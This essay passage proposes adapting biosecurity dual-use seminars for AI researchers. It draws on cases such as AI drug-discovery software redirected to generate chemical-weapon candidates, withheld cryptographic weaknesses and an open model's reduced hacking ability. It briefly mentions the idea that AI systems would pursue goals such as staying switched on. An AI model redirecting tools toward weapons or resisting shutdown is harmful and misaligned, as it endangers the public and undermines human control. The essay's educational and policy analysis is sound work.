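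Rappert and colleagues ask whether education should correct scientists' understanding or help them work the issues out for themselves, and they designed the seminars to do some of both. This is a reasonable defence of the format, since participants had to give reasons and hear other people's. But knowledge still matters, because scientists who could not say how research might contribute to a weapon lacked something they needed to judge their own work.

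Career pressure may also outweigh what scientists learn. The seminar transcripts support this criticism, and so does the newer survey, in which only seven participants thought career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of the three risks and most thought they discouraged it. Teaching cannot change how funders and universities reward people, but it may still help if it reaches scientists early in a project, when those who notice a problem have less finished work to lose. Survey participants rated information risks as a fairly light burden to address during research design, but a much heavier one by the time of writing and publication.

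Another criticism is that education diverts attention from binding measures. Governments that cannot agree on inspections or laws can easily agree that awareness matters, and the BTWC's members turned to codes of conduct after failing to reach such an agreement. But binding review still needs people who can recognise what to submit. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, created after the Fink Committee's report, identified scientists' education as a central issue because reviewers cannot expect consistent judgements if awareness is low or uneven.

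Education can also be part of a binding measure. At the treaty's 2005 meeting, Germany called for compulsory risk-management training at universities. It also proposed licences for people working in genetic engineering or with disease-causing microorganisms, which would require training on the BTWC. The criticism therefore applies mainly to governments that offer education instead of rules.

Seminar participants also worried that publicising misuse informs people who intend it. Rappert and Dando limited the added danger by using cases already in print. Collecting such cases and explaining their significance still saves a hostile reader some work. However, most people in the audiences had never heard of the best-known case, so without discussion well-meaning scientists were going uninformed, while anyone looking for the article could still find it. The benefits of teaching from published cases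 outweigh the risks, but that would not be true of an unpublished method or of detailed speculation about how to improve an attack.

The hardest doubt to answer is that there is no agreed way to measure how ethics teaching affects conduct. Deliberate misuse is too rare for a university to judge a course by counting incidents before and after it. An exam can test what students know about the treaty, but not whether they will delay a paper that might win them a grant. Greene and colleagues compared what scientists do with what they think others should do, which offers an intermediate measure. Teachers could repeat the comparison some months after a seminar, ideally also in departments that had not held one, to see whether the gap had narrowed. The answers would still be self-reported, and a seminar might only teach people which answers sound responsible, so records of projects that scientists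 had referred for review would be stronger evidence.

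## Adapting the seminar for AI researchers

In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, to give a talk on how someone might misuse such tools. The company's scientists had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins but had never considered the question. To prepare the talk, they changed software that normally steered away from toxic molecules so that it looked for them instead. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published the result in 2022 as a warning, and wrote of misuse, "We are not trained to consider it". *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, notes that nobody made or tested the molecules. The experiment therefore showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but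 not how toxic the molecules would be.

Urbina and colleagues wanted more ethics training for science and computing students. Hendrix (2022) reports in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* that they also suggested a hotline to the authorities and an industry code of conduct under which companies would train their employees. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, listed education among the ways to build a culture of responsibility in AI research. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), a study of researchers who work on language software, argues that the potential harms of research should be a core part of researchers' training. BlueDot Impact's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity* advises people on its courses and hackathons, some of whom build AI tools, to find experienced mentors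 and to ask who would benefit if their work became public.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) have gone furthest in practice. They began a three-year educational initiative in 2023, with European Union support. According to SIPRI, the first of four planned two-day workshops for science and engineering students took place that November, and a later one in Tallinn had 18 students. If all four were that size, they reached about 70 people. The two organisations have since produced teaching material that others can use, UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025), which deals specifically with the misuse of civilian AI.

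No AI programme appears to have used Rappert and Dando's seminars as its model. The closest link is that Kaffee and colleagues' paper cites a 2013 article Dando co-wrote on educating life scientists. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) draws on the life sciences' experience with dual use to decide what to test AI models for, rather than how to teach the people who build them. Using the seminars for AI researchers therefore relies on an analogy with life scientists, whose value depends on how similar the two groups and their circumstances are.

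In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Sam Weiss Evans uses the drug-discovery case to argue that teaching would not be enough. Evans points out that scientists are neither trained to consider the social consequences of their work nor rewarded for doing so, and that the company's scientists learned of the danger only because someone happened to invite them to a conference. Evans wants funders to support work on security throughout a project, and grant panels to include people from outside the field. Evans also wants training from high school to postgraduate level, so the criticism applies to training that leaves scientists' rewards unchanged.

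### What AI researchers know about misuse

The most relevant figures come from a survey of language researchers that Kaffee and colleagues ran between April and June 2022. They define dual use as the malicious reuse of work done without harmful intent. Of the 48 people who completed the survey, 77% called the issue somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The most common answer to a question about prevention, at 31.8%, was that they took no steps. Another 22.7% tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse, but did not explain how they could tell.

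These respondents seem more aware than the biologists Rappert and Dando met, but the samples are very different. Rappert and Dando visited departments and asked everyone in the room, whereas Kaffee and colleagues advertised a survey about misuse online, and only 48 of the 256 people who opened it finished. Those 48 were probably more interested than most, although one of them wrote "Please don't ruin science." Nearly all were in Europe or North America. They also answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the survey is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

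Other surveys concern different risks. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received answers from 111 AI experts, mostly academics. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. It concerns whether people can control AI, and a researcher could know it well without ever having asked who might misuse a dataset.

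Field also gave participants one of four short texts to read and compared their opinions before and after. The changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Three texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth, a news article about blocking the malicious use of AI, served as the neutral baseline. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how to educate researchers about misuse, though it suggests that a few minutes' reading is unlikely to change experts' minds.

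Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers in 2022, again mainly about risks from AI itself. According to Field, Gates found that they preferred technical material by people in their own field to philosophical arguments. This finding can help anyone choosing cases for a seminar.

### An illustrative hour

The plan below is an untested illustration. It has only two main cases because Rappert and Dando found that discussion of their first few slides filled most of the hour.

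| Minutes | What the moderator presents | Question | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The purpose of the hour and its ground rules | No question for discussion | None |
| 5–28 | Cryptographic findings that two companies withheld | Should the companies publish their methods? | If others will find the weaknesses anyway, what does withholding achieve? |
| 28–50 | A model whose makers reduced its hacking ability | Should they have built it for open release? | Which other model should we compare it with, and why? |
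| 50–60 | The participants' own work | What will your group release next, and who will check it for misuse? | What would you do if the check found a problem a week before the deadline? |

The publication case dates from 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the public faced no immediate threat, urged everyone to move to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses, and kept their methods secret.

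Participants who favour publication will probably say that defenders need to know. The moderator can ask which defenders they mean and what those defenders need. The announcement is enough for a bank, which needs to know only that it should replace its systems, but a cryptographer who wants to check the claim needs the mathematics.

This case is also useful for discussing the inevitability argument. In their statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, yet the companies withheld their own discoveries. This is consistent if the aim is to gain time, since both companies expect to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. The moderator can ask how long a delay would have to be to justify the secrecy. A participant who answers "six months" accepts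 that restraint can be worthwhile even if others are certain to make the same discovery eventually.

The moderator also needs to challenge people who support the secrecy. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes new attacks that the company had published in July on a digital signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. The moderator might ask whether that is the right dividing line between publishing and withholding, whether two companies and one government should decide for users everywhere, and what the companies should have done if no replacement standards had existed. Withholding is more attractive here than it was for mousepox because a remedy is available.

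The second case is about whether to build a capability at all. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before releasing the weights, the numerical values that let anyone run and modify the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%.

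The cuts look more or less effective depending on the comparison. The released model failed twice as often as the uncut version, but it still succeeded more than twice as often as K3, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement. A rival open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, so the release arguably gave attackers little they did not already have. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, quotes Moonshot as aiming not to publish weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capabilities. A moderator can ask what happens if every developer adopts that rule. Each could match the most capable open model without taking responsibility for the general level, which would still rise whenever one developer broke the rule.

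Participants who want tighter limits should have to answer Moonshot's argument that open models also help organisations find flaws in their own software. The hacking ability was foreseeable, unlike the mousepox result, so the group can discuss what a review before the project should have decided and who should have done it.

Participants can discuss both cases without describing an attack. The moderator should not let them guess which algorithms are weak or how to restore what Moonshot removed. This matters more than it did in the biology seminars, because AI researchers with laptops could start testing a guess during the session.

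A group that works on chemistry or biology might prefer the drug-discovery case. In the slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins says that the Swiss laboratory approved the article before submission and that the editor and reviewers then removed further details. Publication took five months. Ekins credits the publication with increasing engagement with dual use, but asks whether the article should have been published.

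### Whom to reach and who should moderate

A research group's regular meeting, in a university or a company, is the closest equivalent of the departmental seminar and has much the same advantages. Respondents to Kaffee and colleagues' survey mostly considered misuse when choosing a project or writing it up, and less after submission. A seminar could influence what a group builds if it is held while the group is planning its next project. Just before a deadline, it will mostly influence the wording of the paper.

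Courses for students are easier to arrange but miss many of the people the seminar should reach. Kaffee and colleagues point out that formal research training does not reach everyone who builds language tools, so they want other safeguards alongside it. Independent developers who modify open models may not belong to a department or company team. Online communities and hackathons are more likely to reach them, but a moderator would find it harder to sustain a discussion there.

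Reaching 10,000 researchers would take about 340 seminars. One pair of moderators holding a seminar a week for 40 weeks a year would need eight and a half years to run them all. Nine pairs could finish within a year, so the main constraint is training the moderators. Reaching the same number through workshops the size of the one in Tallinn would take more than 550 two-day events. Organisers with a small budget should start with groups that are about to release something widely usable.

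Gates's finding suggests that one moderator should be a working AI researcher, who can answer technical questions and whom the audience will see as a colleague. The other should know security policy. Neither should work for a company in the cases or manage the people in the room. They should expect some participants to see the subject as a cover for national rivalry, as some South African audiences did. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned American chips, so the discussion could easily turn to whether the company is trustworthy. Pairing its case with an American one helps, and the moderator can also ask whether the answers would change if the companies swapped countries.

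### Measuring the effect

Participants should answer a short questionnaire about a week before the seminar. It should have separate questions about misuse, accidents and loss of control, because someone worried about one may never have thought about another. Another question could be whether they have heard of the drug-discovery experiment, a rough counterpart to Rappert and Dando's question about mousepox. It would be more useful to describe an imaginary release and ask participants what they would do and why. Evaluators should ask the same questions again soon after the seminar and six months later, changing the imaginary release each time so that nobody can repeat a remembered answer.

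A comparison group is essential because AI news changes quickly. An announcement like the one on cryptography could raise awareness everywhere in the same week, and evaluators who only tested participants before and after the seminar would wrongly attribute the change to it. Evaluators could recruit groups that all want a seminar, then draw lots to decide which have it now and which wait six months. This would also avoid comparing volunteers with groups that refused.

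The number of groups needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that 20% of researchers without a seminar can show that they checked their latest project for misuse, and that a worthwhile seminar would raise this to 35%. If everyone's behaviour were independent, evaluators would need about 140 people on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. But colleagues tend to behave alike. If 5% of the variation lies between groups, then groups of 29 increase the requirement by a factor of 1 + (28 × 0.05) = 2.4, to about 330 people, or 12 groups, on each side. Field lost about a fifth of participants before the last part of a single survey, so 15 groups on each side would be safer. Rappert and Dando held more than 15 seminars in their first series.

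The later check should look at what people did. Evaluators could examine project plans, release notes and requests for review without knowing which groups had attended. Ethics statements in published papers are weaker evidence, because the main language-research conferences already require them and authors can fill them with standard phrases. Evaluators should not count every delayed or restricted release as a success, since a researcher who considers misuse carefully and then publishes everything may have made the right decision. They should measure whether researchers considered misuse, at what stage, and how they reasoned about it.

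### Where the analogy weakens

Rappert and Dando could take for granted that biological weapons were wrong, because the BTWC had prohibited them for decades. The treaty also covers biological weapons made with AI's help, but no treaty prohibits AI misuse in general. Respondents to Kaffee and colleagues' survey often mentioned manipulation, oppression and surveillance when asked what harms their work might enable. Some governments and companies do these things openly and consider them legitimate. Only 56% of respondents accepted the survey's definition of dual use, and most found it too vague. An AI seminar may have to use part of its hour to discuss what counts as misuse, which the biologists seldom needed to do. Hacking and weapons are easier starting points because more people already agree about them.

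AI work can also spread faster. Some of the biologists argued that publication was fairly safe because few readers could repeat an experiment from an article. This may still be true of a paper describing a difficult training method, but anyone with enough computing power can run a released model immediately, and its makers cannot recall it. The decision to release a model therefore matters more than the decision to publish did in most of biology.

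Companies do much of the most advanced AI work, and an employee who notices a danger often has no authority over the release, whereas the academic biologists in Rappert and Dando's seminars could usually decide for themselves whether to submit a paper. Company staff may also be unable to discuss current projects with outsiders or agree to be recorded, leaving the organisers without the transcripts that Rappert and Dando relied on. Employees could discuss real projects with an internal moderator, but they might speak less freely. Either way, participants need to know whom they can tell about a concern and what that person can stop.

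AI models now do part of the research themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether models can reproduce the results of published papers. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. The Australian team saw that their mice were dying, but a comparable surprise in AI research might first appear in the records of an automated experiment that nobody has read. Teaching can prepare supervisors to look for such results, but it cannot ensure that they have time to, and it does not change the models. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

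Ignorance may not be the main problem at the leading companies. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely. Mills had more than two dozen sources, some of whom feared that executives would put profit before safety. The sources are not a representative sample, and they worried mostly about controlling the models, so they may have thought much less about misuse. But people who already expect commercial pressure to override their warnings will gain little from another alarming case. A moderator would do better to start them with the last question of the illustrative hour, about what happens when someone finds a problem a week before the deadline.
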